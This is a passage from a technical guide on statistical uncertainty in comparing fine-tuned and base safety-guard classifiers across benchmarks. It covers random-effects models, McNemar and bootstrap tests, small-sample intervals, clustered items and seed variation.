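If the claim is about benchmarks of this general kind, a repeat of the study would draw four different ones, so the main source of uncertainty is how much the effect varies between benchmarks. The four means in the running example have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 4.4/√4, or 2.2. Four benchmarks give 3 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from the usual 1.96 to 3.18. The 95% interval for the average effect is therefore 0.0 ± 7.0 points.

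Even this interval is slightly too narrow for a claim about the recipe. The same five guards produced all four means, so an unlucky set of seeds could lower all of them together without increasing the spread between benchmarks.

### The random-effects model

A random-effects model separates real disagreement between benchmarks from measurement noise. It describes the observed difference d_b on benchmark b as

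d_b = μ + u_b + e_b

μ is the average effect over the whole population of benchmarks, and u_b is the amount by which the true effect on b departs from that average. The model assumes that u_b comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², called the between-benchmark variance or heterogeneity. The last term, e_b, is the measurement error, with variance v_b.

A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed differences minus the average v_b. In the running example, if v_b includes only the error from the choice of items, this gives 19.5 − 1.3 = 18.2, so τ is about 4.3 points. That error therefore explains only about 7% of the variance between the four benchmarks.

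The interval of ±7.0 is for μ, the average over many benchmarks. A user who cares about one new benchmark needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the departure of that benchmark from the average:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

Here μ̂ and τ̂ are the estimates of μ and τ, SE(μ̂) is the standard error of μ̂, and t is the multiplier. With 3 degrees of freedom, the prediction interval is 0.0 ± 15.3 points. Some analysts use 2 degrees of freedom, which widens it to ±20.7. The choice makes little difference with 30 benchmarks.

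Testing more items does little to narrow either interval. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint statistical model to nine benchmarks for AI agents. It separates a model's lasting ability from ability specific to one benchmark, without assuming that the second carries over to a new benchmark. Extra tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks, but averaging out the benchmark-specific part requires more benchmarks. In the running example, doubling the items in every benchmark would narrow the interval for μ from ±7.0 to about ±6.9. Doubling the number of benchmarks, with the same spread between them, would narrow it to about ±3.7.

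### Why small, hand-picked panels support this model poorly

Four benchmarks give a very rough estimate of how much benchmarks differ. Under the normal model, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 4.4 points runs from 2.5 to 16.5. With ten benchmarks and the same observed spread, it would still run from 3.0 to 8.1.

Normality is also hard to check with so few benchmarks, and it can be clearly wrong. If we treat UniGuard's eleven F1 changes as a random sample, the average gain is 12 ± 16 points, an interval that includes zero. Eight of the changes are close to zero, and the other three are between 18 and 61 points. The useful finding is that the benchmarks fall into two groups, which a single normal distribution obscures.

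A more basic problem is that τ depends on how the evaluator chose the benchmarks, including how many come from the tuning domain. A panel built to cover different roles will tend to show a wide spread. In the running example, leaving out A, a tuning-domain benchmark, lowers the standard deviation from 4.4 to 2.3.

Well-known benchmarks may also be unrepresentative because developers work to improve their scores on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many general benchmarks on a common scale, counts a benchmark as "optimized for" if at least one leading laboratory reported results on it. MMLU meets this criterion, but GeoBench doesn't. A panel of well-known safety benchmarks could be similarly unrepresentative of tests that a guard's developers hadn't seen.

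Bayesian hierarchical models can produce narrower intervals from a small panel by adding prior information, but the answer may then come largely from the prior. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives a simulated example with two models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A's true accuracy is 50% on all three tasks, while model B's is 52.5% on the smallest task and 50% on the other two.

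When Longjohn and colleagues bootstrapped the questions, the 95% interval for B's lead in average accuracy ran from −1.0 to +5.9 points. The Bayesian model gave an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points, which correctly favoured B. However, they had centred its priors on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, with a weight equal to about 4,000 extra questions per task. A and B had the same number of correct answers on the two large tasks, so any lead for B there came from the prior. An evaluator comparing real guards doesn't know in advance which one is better.

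### The case for claims about unseen benchmarks

People usually want to know how a guard will perform on inputs outside the benchmarks. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) notes that a fixed set of tasks makes it difficult to reason about performance beyond the benchmark. If a paper concludes from four benchmarks that its recipe "improves guards", readers will apply the conclusion to other benchmarks, and an interval that ignores how much the effect varies between benchmarks will make them too confident.

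Demšar (2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers over several datasets. The test treats each dataset as one observation. The evaluator ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the sum of the ranks for the gains with the sum for the losses. In the running example, the gains on A and B rank 4 and 1, and the losses on D and C rank 3 and 2. Both sums are 5, so the test gives no evidence in either direction.

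This test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the datasets are independent draws. It needs at least six datasets to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value with five is 0.0625. Treating UniGuard's eight standard tests as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, even though two of the datasets supply two tests each.

The unit of analysis can also affect whether a leaderboard distinguishes between models. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), the models were clearly distinguishable when the analysis treated each question as a separate observation. When it used academic subjects as the units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could plausibly have ranked fourth. The differences between models varied more across subjects than across versions of the prompt.

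*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends a related method, which is to use explicit statistical models for benchmark results. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which applies to items like them. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has wider intervals.

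Keller and colleagues applied a mixed model, which combines fixed and random effects, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They treated questions within a benchmark as the random units, so their work supports the logic of treating benchmarks as random but doesn't show that a few safety benchmarks behave like a random sample.

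A mixed model for guards must also let the effect of fine-tuning vary between benchmarks. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods for predicting the time until an event, gives each dataset a random intercept to account for its difficulty. Its model also lets the effect of a method depend on recorded features of the dataset, such as its size. Subtracting the base guard's score from the fine-tuned guard's score already removes the general difficulty of each benchmark. The remaining variation is in the effect of tuning, and the model needs a random slope to capture it.

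A model without a random slope treats the effect of tuning as the same on every benchmark. For the running example, it would give a narrow interval around a gain of roughly 2 points, despite the losses on C and D. *AI Cartography* (2026), which studies what drives scores across many benchmarks, includes such slopes for the effect of model size and estimates how much of their variation comes from the benchmark.

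### The case for a named panel

Those who confine their claims to a named panel point out that nobody has defined the population that safety benchmarks supposedly sample. It might include every public dataset, every test someone could write, or every kind of traffic a product might receive, and each would give a different μ. A result for A, B, C and D is narrower, but other people can check it exactly.

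A wide interval for unseen benchmarks can also hide a loss that matters. A team could report 0.0 ± 7.0 as "no significant change", even though the mean loss on D was 4.0 points and four of the five guards did worse there than the base guard. Someone deciding whether to release the guard would find it more useful to know about a probable loss on harmless look-alikes and their harmful counterparts than about the uncertainty for a hypothetical set of benchmarks.

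With four to ten hand-picked benchmarks, it is safer to base the verdict on the named panel. The evaluator can still report τ to describe how much the results differ across benchmarks, but shouldn't present the interval for μ as a measured margin for new benchmarks. To make claims about unseen benchmarks, the evaluator needs to draw perhaps 20 or more benchmarks from a written list by a stated rule. With 20 benchmarks and the spread in the running example, the interval for μ would be about ±2.1 points. A suite of 44 source datasets, like HiveTraceGuard-Pro's, is large enough for this kind of estimate, but size alone doesn't make it a random sample.

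### What to print beside a pooled number

An evaluator who reports a pooled effect should also report every δ_b, the weights, and the pooled effect recomputed with each benchmark left out in turn. For each recomputation, the evaluator scales up the remaining weights proportionally so that they sum to 1.

| Benchmark left out | Equal weights | Item weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| A: held-out tuning data | −2.0 | −1.5 |
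| B: other harms | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| C: jailbreaks | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| D: harmless look-alikes and harmful counterparts | +1.3 | +2.5 |

With item weights, the gain disappears only when benchmark A is removed, so it depends on the tuning domain. The +1.9 alone would not show this.

One unusual benchmark can also shift the average of a longer panel substantially. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 76.6 for WildGuard over seven response-classification tests, with scores from 43.1 on SEval to 92.6 on SafeRLHF. Without SEval, the average is 82.2. The difference doesn't justify dropping SEval, which may test the kind of response that WildGuard handles badly.

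The evaluator should also say whether the benchmarks use different scoring rules. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean attack success rate over eight jailbreak tests, with a breakdown by attack. For most of the tests, an attack counts as successful if any of five sampled answers is harmful, but PAIR, in which another model repeatedly refines the attack, has its own rule. A one-point change on PAIR may therefore mean something different from a one-point change on another test, even though both have the same weight in the mean.

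Rescaling the scores before averaging also changes the weights. Longjohn and colleagues describe a common method that subtracts a low reference score from each score, then divides by the gap between the high and low reference scores. If that gap is 20 points on one benchmark and 40 on another, a one-point gain counts twice as much on the first. The reported weights should include this factor.

For the running example, one could write: "With equal weights over A, B, C and D, the average change in balanced accuracy was 0.0 points. The change was +6.0 on A, +0.5 on B, −2.5 on C and −4.0 on D. Without A, the average was −2.0."

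## Uncertainty from the test items: paired tests for two fixed models

On benchmark D, the fine-tuned guard from seed 4 scored 6 points below the base guard. To estimate how much this difference could change with another draw of prompts, we keep both guards' weights, templates and thresholds fixed and vary only the prompts.

### The paired standard error and McNemar's test

The calculation starts from a count of how often the two guards were right on the same prompts.

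| | Fine-tuned guard right | Fine-tuned guard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base guard right | 298 | 42 |
| Base guard wrong | 18 | 42 |

The base guard got 85% of the prompts right and the fine-tuned guard 79%. They were both right or both wrong on most prompts, and the difference comes entirely from the other 60, the discordant items. Only the base guard was right on 42 of these (losses), and only the fine-tuned guard was right on 18 (gains).

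Give each item a value of +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. With G gains and L losses among n items, the average value is the difference in accuracy:

d = (G − L) / n

The squared values are 1 on discordant items and 0 elsewhere, so their average is (G + L)/n. Subtracting d² gives the variance of the values, and dividing by n gives the variance of their average. The paired standard error is therefore

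SE(d) = √( ((G + L)/n − d²) / n )

For seed 4, the standard error of the difference is √((0.15 − 0.0036)/400), or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −9.8 to −2.3 points. D has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so these figures hold for both accuracy and balanced accuracy.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the discordant counts. If the two guards were equally accurate on prompts like these, each discordant item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is

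χ² = (L − G)² / (L + G)

which comes to 24²/60, or 9.6, with a p-value of about 0.002. An exact version skips the chi-squared approximation and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 in 60 tosses of a fair coin. That gives about 0.003.

This is good evidence that the guard from seed 4 is worse than the base guard on prompts like those in D, but not good evidence that the next guard trained with the recipe will also be worse. The guard from seed 3 scored +1.0 on the same prompts, and testing the seed 4 guard on more prompts would not have shown that.

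### How much pairing helps

If the team had tested each guard on a separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error would have been √(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.79 × 0.21/400), or 2.7 points. Pairing lowers it because a prompt that is hard for one guard is often hard for the other. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and here the correlation between the guards' results is about 0.5, which halves the variance. Without pairing, the team would need about 800 prompts per guard for the same precision.

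Comparing separate intervals for the two guards loses this advantage. The base guard's accuracy is 85 ± 3.5% and the fine-tuned guard's is 79 ± 4.0%. These intervals overlap, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the difference is not significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences question by question when two language models answer the same questions.

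Pairing reduces the margin of error more when the two guards share more errors. In *OSGuard*, GPT 5.1 had an accuracy of 63.3 ± 5.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60.2 ± 5.4%. Treating these as independent would give a margin of ±7.5 points for the difference, while the paired bootstrap gave ±6.2. DeAction, a guard that here ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 2.2 points below the same model with a simpler prompt, and pairing cut the margin for that difference from about ±7.6 to ±5.6. We would expect a larger reduction when both guards use the same underlying model. A fine-tuned guard also starts from its base guard's weights, although heavy tuning could leave the two with few errors in common.

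### Metrics other than accuracy

McNemar's test compares accuracy, and it can miss a very large difference between guards when one class is much larger than the other. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Meta's PromptGuard with Mamba-130M, a small language model they had fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks. On a test set with 3,196 jailbreaks and only 100 benign prompts, McNemar's test gave p = 0.076, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

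PromptGuard had flagged every benign prompt, however, while Mamba had let 58 of the 100 through. The discordant counts by class follow from this.

| | Only Mamba right | Only PromptGuard right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 benign prompts | 58 | 0 |
| 3,196 jailbreaks | 1 | 81 |

The two guards differ clearly in each class, but in opposite directions. When the classes are combined, the counts are 59 against 81, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Mamba's balanced accuracy is about 28 points higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Majhi and colleagues warn that the two guards are not interchangeable.

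For balanced accuracy, the evaluator can apply the paired formula to each class and combine the results:

SE = ½ √(SE_unsafe² + SE_safe²)

F1 and AUPRC don't break down into a separate value for each item. The effect of one extra false alarm on F1, for example, depends on how many other items the guard flagged. The paired bootstrap handles these metrics, and balanced accuracy too, with the same few steps:

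1. Save both guards' verdicts, or scores, on every item.
2. Draw items with replacement within each class, as many as the class contains. For D, this means 200 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.
3. Calculate the metric for both guards on this same draw.
4. Subtract the base guard's result from the fine-tuned guard's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

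Using a separate draw for each guard in step 3 would undo the pairing and bring back the standard error of 2.7. Drawing within each class keeps the share of unsafe items constant, which is right for a benchmark whose builders fixed that share. If they sampled live traffic without fixing the share, the evaluator should draw from all items together, because the share would vary from sample to sample. This choice can matter a lot for F1 and AUPRC.

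Each repetition must recalculate the whole metric, including its denominator. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that warn users about rental scams. Llama 3.1 8B named the right cause of the problem in 28 of the 58 cases where it stepped in. Another set of conversations would have changed both counts, so the researchers recalculated both in every repetition. For precision, this means recounting the flagged items each time.

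ROC-AUC has its own formula, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. For each unsafe item, the evaluator calculates the share of safe items with a lower score, counting ties as half. For each safe item, the evaluator calculates the share of unsafe items with a higher score. The average of either set of shares is the guard's ROC-AUC. After doing this for both guards, the evaluator subtracts one guard's share from the other's on every item. If these differences have variance S_u² among the n_u unsafe items and S_s² among the n_s safe ones, then

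SE(difference in AUC) = √(S_u²/n_u + S_s²/n_s)

The item-by-item subtraction does the pairing, so no resampling is necessary.

### Small sets and rates near 0 or 1

The standard error formulas assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, which fails in small sets. Suppose a fine-tuned guard has five losses and no gains. McNemar's chi-squared is 5.0, with a p-value of about 0.025, but the exact version gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With fewer than six discordant items, the exact test can't reach 0.05, so a non-significant result means very little.

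For a single rate, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width when a guard makes no errors. So does the bootstrap, because the resamples contain no errors either. Gemini 3 Pro Preview classified all 49 ordinary desktop actions in *OSGuard* correctly, and its bootstrapped F1 there was 1.00 ± 0.00. In the scam benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B raised no alarm in 60 legitimate conversations, and the bootstrap interval for its false-positive rate was 0.0% to 0.0%.

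The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this because it is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. If a guard makes no errors on n independent items, the upper limit for its error rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 7.3% for the 49 actions and 6.0% for the 60 conversations. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026), an audit of classifiers for babies' cries, reports limits of this kind. One classifier got all 30 test clips right, so the lower limit for its accuracy is 88.4%. Wu also gives a limit of 96.0% for three seeds pooled, which seems too optimistic because it counts 90 results from the same 30 clips as if they were independent.

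Wilson's interval is a good choice when a guard makes few errors. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) compared a panel of language-model judges with human labels of whether an agent had acted safely. The judges agreed with the humans in 66 of 84 cases. Wilson's interval for this agreement rate is 68.7% to 86.0%, while the normal formula gives 69.8% to 87.3%. The two intervals differ more as the rate approaches 0 or 1.

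A Bayesian interval combines the counts with a prior distribution for the rate. With a uniform prior, no alarms in 60 conversations gives a 95% interval of 0.04% to 5.9%. To compare two guards, the evaluator can put a prior on the four cells of the table of right and wrong verdicts, draw many tables from the posterior, and compute the difference between the guards in each. This gives a sensible interval even when the guards agree on every item, which makes the paired standard error zero. On D, with 60 discordant items, the Bayesian interval would hardly differ from the earlier one.

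In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation, are usually too narrow in small evaluations. They recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. Benchmark D as a whole, with 200 prompts per class, is near the threshold of a few hundred datapoints, and any subcategory of it would be well below.

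### Items from the same source

All of these methods treat each item as an independent draw, but guard benchmarks often contain many items made from one source, such as paraphrases of a prompt, the same prompt in several jailbreak templates, or turns from one conversation. A guard that recognises the underlying request will tend to classify all of its versions correctly.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) applies 13 attack techniques to 720 base requests to produce 6,406 jailbreak prompts. Only 100 of the base requests are harmless, and they supply roughly 900 of the prompts. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 10% of these 900. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about ±2 percentage points. If the guard treated all versions of a request alike, the margin would be about ±6 points, because the 900 prompts would hold no more information than 100.

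Real guards fall somewhere between these extremes. For clusters of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With nine versions per request and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.4, so 900 prompts are worth about 265 independent ones. In a comparison of two guards, ρ is the correlation between the gains and losses, not between the guards' individual verdicts. It may be smaller, but a template that the fine-tuned guard has learned to flag could also turn a whole cluster into losses.

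The remedy is to resample the sources. In the bootstrap, the evaluator draws base requests with replacement and includes every version of each request drawn. There is also a formula. Let x_i be the +1, 0 or −1 for item i, and let T_c be the sum of x_i − d over the items in cluster c. The clustered standard error is

SE(d) = √(Σ_c T_c²) / n

With one item per cluster, this reduces to the paired standard error above.

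Suppose the 400 prompts in D were 200 prompts, each in two wordings, and each guard always gave both wordings the same result. The 42 losses and 18 gains would then come from 21 and 9 distinct prompts. The standard error for seed 4 would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 points, and McNemar's p-value from 0.002 to about 0.03.

Accounting for clustering widened the interval in the scam benchmark. Xu and colleagues wrote 300 conversations from 20 rental scenarios, with 15 versions of each. Llama 3.1 8B raised false alarms in 19 of the 60 legitimate conversations, or 31.7%. Xu and colleagues resampled the scenarios and got an interval of 15.0% to 50.0%. Wilson's formula, which treats the 60 conversations as independent, gives 21% to 44%.

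Clustering doesn't always widen an interval. GPT-4.1-mini stepped in on half of the 240 scam conversations, and the clustered interval for that rate is 44.6% to 55.4%, narrower than the 43.7% to 56.3% from the normal formula. This is probably because every scenario contains the same four types of scam in equal numbers. Drawing whole scenarios keeps that mix fixed, whereas drawing single conversations would add variation that a new set built to the same plan wouldn't have. Something similar could happen on D if each harmless prompt is paired with its harmful counterpart. A guard that becomes stricter on a topic may start to get the harmless prompt wrong and the harmful one right, and the two changes cancel within the pair.

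Shang and colleagues had to deal with clustered test rows throughout AURA-Eval. They cut each of 157 recorded runs of AI agents just after a risk appeared, and sometimes again just before the agent acted. They then altered one feature at a time, such as whether a person could review the action. This produced 1,249 test rows, or about eight per original run. The evaluated model continued from each cut, and the judges decided whether its next action was safe.

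For every model, they compared the rate of unsafe actions in scenarios with a safe way to fulfil the request and in scenarios without one. They resampled the 157 runs 10,000 times, keeping all rows from a run together. The rate was higher without a safe way for all 20 models, and every 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Both results held when they used only the 408 pairs of scenarios that differ in little besides whether a safe way exists. This is not surprising, because the gaps are large. For the strongest general-purpose models, the rates were 5.4% to 7.4% with a safe way and 26.8% to 40.0% without one.

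When related results are grouped, the interval for a smaller effect can widen to include zero. Wu compared two ways of adapting an audio model when only one labelled cry per class was available. In each of ten rounds, Wu drew a new set of labelled cries and trained on it with three seeds. The difference in F1 was −0.052. Treating the 30 results as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to −0.006, which excludes zero. Averaging the three seeds within each round first gave −0.124 to +0.020, which includes zero. Wu's related results come from training runs rather than test items, but treating them as independent is the same error.

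Repeated verdicts on one item also form a cluster. If a guard's verdicts vary between runs and an evaluator runs 1,400 prompts five times, the 7,000 verdicts form only 1,400 clusters. The simplest solution is to average the five results for each prompt and then resample the prompts.

Identifying the clusters can be harder than accounting for them. Wu grouped clips by whatever the metadata recorded, and in one collection every clip was its own group. Comparing the audio then showed that some clips overlapped because they had been cut from the same long recording. Resampling by the metadata groups would have treated these clips as independent. A guard benchmark without records of its templates and base prompts has the same problem, so an evaluator may have to group the items by text similarity.

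Some *OSGuard* actions also share a task, since 58 of the 324 come from runs of 45 modified tasks. The bootstrap resampled actions individually, so its intervals are probably slightly too narrow.

Resampling clusters gives a reliable interval only when there are many of them. With 20 scenarios, the interval is already rough, and with five it would be unreliable no matter how many items each scenario contained. Resampling base requests also keeps the 13 attack techniques in BELLS-O fixed, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how the results would change with other techniques.

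### Very small p-values

Large test sets can produce very small p-values for unimportant differences. Majhi and colleagues compared a support vector machine, which classifies prompts from the words in them, with LightGBM, a set of decision trees that uses similar features. Of 5,924 test prompts, 54 were classified correctly only by the support vector machine and 94 only by LightGBM (p = 0.0013). This p-value is similar to the one for seed 4 on D, but the difference in accuracy is 0.7 points here and 6 points there. LightGBM's F1 was higher by 0.0064. LightGBM took 49 milliseconds per prompt and the support vector machine took 3, so an operator could reasonably prefer the support vector machine even though it was significantly less accurate.

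With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, the p-value would fall below 10⁻²⁴, but the difference would still be 0.7 points. The difference and its interval (about 0.3 to 1.1 points with the original number of prompts) show how large the effect is and how precisely it is estimated, which the p-value alone does not.

The p-value is also too small if the items are clustered. Majhi and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their nine public sources, but that would not remove different prompts built on the same jailbreak template. If the 148 discordant prompts came from a few dozen templates, the evidence for LightGBM would be much weaker than a p-value of 0.0013 implies.

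A p-value also doesn't indicate whether a result will transfer to other data. On the same 5,924 prompts, Mamba-130M alone was right on 1,962 and WildGuard alone on 130 (p below 10⁻³⁰⁰), so Mamba-130M led by 30.9 ± 1.3 points. On the set with 3,196 jailbreaks, which came from only five of the nine sources, the counts were 554 and 83, and the lead was 14.3 ± 1.4 points. Both leads are highly significant, yet each lies far outside the other's interval.

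The order of the two CPU classifiers reversed on the set from those five sources. The support vector machine had an F1 of 0.424 and LightGBM 0.412, and both missed about three-quarters of the attacks. Majhi and colleagues had retrained both classifiers on a different mix of sources for this test, so some of the change may come from the training rather than the test items.

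## Uncertainty from training seeds

On the same 400 prompts of benchmark D, the five fine-tuned guards scored between 9 points below and 1 point above the base guard. Adding prompts would not make the next training run more predictable. We measure this uncertainty by repeating the training with new seeds while keeping the prompts fixed.

### What a seed changes

The seed determines which pseudo-random numbers the training software draws. In fine-tuning, these numbers usually set the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights, such as those in a classification head or a LoRA adapter. They also determine which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step to limit overfitting. Changing the seed does not change the training data, the learning rate or the number of updates.

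In some training recipes, the seed controls few things. Alderete and colleagues trained all the weights of a model to write a one-word verdict and added no new weights, so the seed set only the order of the data and any dropout. Even so, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model flagged had a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points across 15 seeds.

Evaluators should check in the code what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, the seed did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. This may not have mattered much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082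 when both did. These estimates are rough because each comes from five models, but they suggest that varying either source alone produces most of the variation seen when both vary.

If a training recipe has several stages, we also need to check which stages were rerun with each seed. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of the last stage but started every run from the same output of the earlier stages. It warns that the resulting spread doesn't measure the variation of the full pipeline.

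Even if the seed controls everything it should, a seed interval covers only reruns of one training recipe on one dataset. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of variation at a time in five tasks, two of them text classification, with 200 runs for each source. Redrawing the data caused the most variation, which they attribute largely to the limited size of the test sets. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as a new data order. Repeating the search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) added about as much variance as new initial weights, and a team that tunes once and then runs five seeds doesn't measure it.

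### Different results from the same seed

Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different guards. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because the GPU rounds intermediate sums, a different order can give a slightly different total, and hundreds of updates can amplify the difference.

Alderete and colleagues retrained one of their LoRA guards with the same seed on the same type of processor, and its labels changed on 132 of the 1,709 test prompts. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the change in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. A guard with all its weights trained gave exactly the same outputs when they retrained it.

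Hardware noise can also change a model's weights without much effect on its score. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained an image generator 24 times with the same seed. The weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the quality score was 0.047, compared with 0.44 across 25 different seeds.

An interval computed across seeds needs no extra term for this noise, because every run already contains some of it. But the seed number alone isn't enough to recreate a guard, so teams should save the weights. Many training libraries have a deterministic mode that makes runs easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make a result more typical of the training recipe.

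### The interval for one base guard and several fine-tuned guards

A released base guard with fixed decoding has no training seed in this comparison, because nobody retrains it. Its score on a benchmark is a constant, M_b(f_0), and each seed s gives one difference:

d_s = M_b(f_s) − M_b(f_0)

The K differences form a single sample, so the appropriate test is a one-sample t-test. The 95% interval for their average is

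d̄ ± t × s_d / √K

where d̄ is the mean of the differences, s_d is their standard deviation, and t is the multiplier for K − 1 degrees of freedom. With five seeds, t is 2.78. For the running example, this gives the following intervals.

| Benchmark | Mean | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from seeds | 95% interval, seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: held-out tuning data | +6.0 | 0.8 | 0.35 | +5.0 to +7.0 |
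| B: other harms | +0.5 | 1.1 | 0.50 | −0.9 to +1.9 |
| C: jailbreaks | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.89 | −5.0 to 0.0 |
| D: harmless look-alikes and harmful counterparts | −4.0 | 3.7 | 1.67 | −8.6 to +0.6 |

The interval for C just excludes zero, with an upper end of −0.02 before rounding. If seed 3 had scored +0.1 on C instead of 0, the interval would include zero. D has a larger average loss than C, but its interval includes zero because results vary more across seeds. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the recipe harms performance on C but not on D.

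These intervals also leave out the error from the choice of items. That error is about as large as the seed error on D and twice as large on A, so a claim about new items needs an interval that includes both errors.

### Copying the base score

Some analysis scripts require two columns of equal length, so the evaluator may copy the base guard's score once for each seed. The copies add no information, but they can make the interval too narrow.

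A paired test on the copies doesn't change the result, because it uses the same K differences. An ordinary two-sample t-test, however, treats the copies as five independent runs with identical scores. The standard error of D remains 1.67, but the degrees of freedom rise from 4 to 8, so the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.31. The interval becomes −7.9 to −0.1, which excludes zero. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gives the correct 4 degrees of freedom.

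### How the number of seeds affects the interval

More seeds narrow the interval in two ways. The standard error falls in proportion to 1/√K, and the multiplier falls because more runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation. The table holds the standard deviations on A and D fixed.

| Seeds | Multiplier | Margin on A | Margin on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±7.1 | ±33.6 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±2.0 | ±9.3 |
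| 5 | 2.78 | ±1.0 | ±4.6 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.6 | ±2.7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±0.4 | ±1.8 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the margin, so the two extra runs are usually worth paying for.

The multiplier is large for three seeds because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Alderete and colleagues list the scores of 15 encoders (models that read the whole prompt at once) trained with LoRA. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points overall. Grouped in threes by seed order, they have standard deviations of 3.3, 0.8, 2.0, 0.7 and 2.6. The first group alone would give a margin of ±8.3 points, while the fourth would give ±1.8.

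The t-interval also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds, which can't be checked with only five runs. The assumption is wrong if a training recipe usually works but occasionally produces a much worse guard. If one run in three fails this way, a team that trains three guards has a 30% chance of seeing no failures, in which case its interval will be too narrow and too high.

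### When the base score can vary

A base guard's score is constant only if its setup is fixed. If the guard samples its verdicts at a temperature above 0, the score varies between passes over the benchmark. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that at a temperature of 0.7, randomness in generation added to the randomness in training, sometimes substantially. Averaging every guard's score over several passes reduces the variation due to sampling. Repeated passes of the base guard measure only variation in decoding, so they can't replace training runs.

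When an untuned language model is prompted to act as a guard, the wording of the prompt is another source of variation. In Alderete and colleagues' study, the prompted model, Ministral 3 8B, scored 5.75 points below the LoRA encoders on the tuning domain. Seed variation alone would put a margin of about ±1.1 points around that gap, but the team also allowed for other reasonable prompts and reported an interval of 1.3 to 10.2 points. The wider interval suits a claim about what prompting the model can achieve. If the product will use one particular prompt, that prompt is part of the base guard and its wording adds no uncertainty.

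### Comparing two fine-tuned arms

A comparison between two recipes needs a two-sample test, because another set of seeds would change both averages. If the arms have standard deviations s_f and s_g over K_f and K_g seeds, the standard error of the difference between their means is

SE = √(s_f²/K_f + s_g²/K_g)

Suppose the team trained a control arm with five seeds and its scores on D varied as much as the first arm's. The standard error would be 2.4 points, and the margin would be ±5.5 instead of ±4.6. The margin grows proportionally less than the standard error because the second arm also adds degrees of freedom.

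Many teams use the same seed numbers in both arms, and it is tempting to subtract the scores seed by seed. With equal numbers of seeds, this pairing gives

SE = √((s_f² + s_g² − 2r·s_f·s_g) / K)

where r is the correlation between the two arms' scores. Pairing reduces the standard error only if r is positive, meaning that a seed that is lucky in one arm tends to be lucky in the other. It also leaves only K − 1 degrees of freedom, so a small positive correlation may not be worth it.

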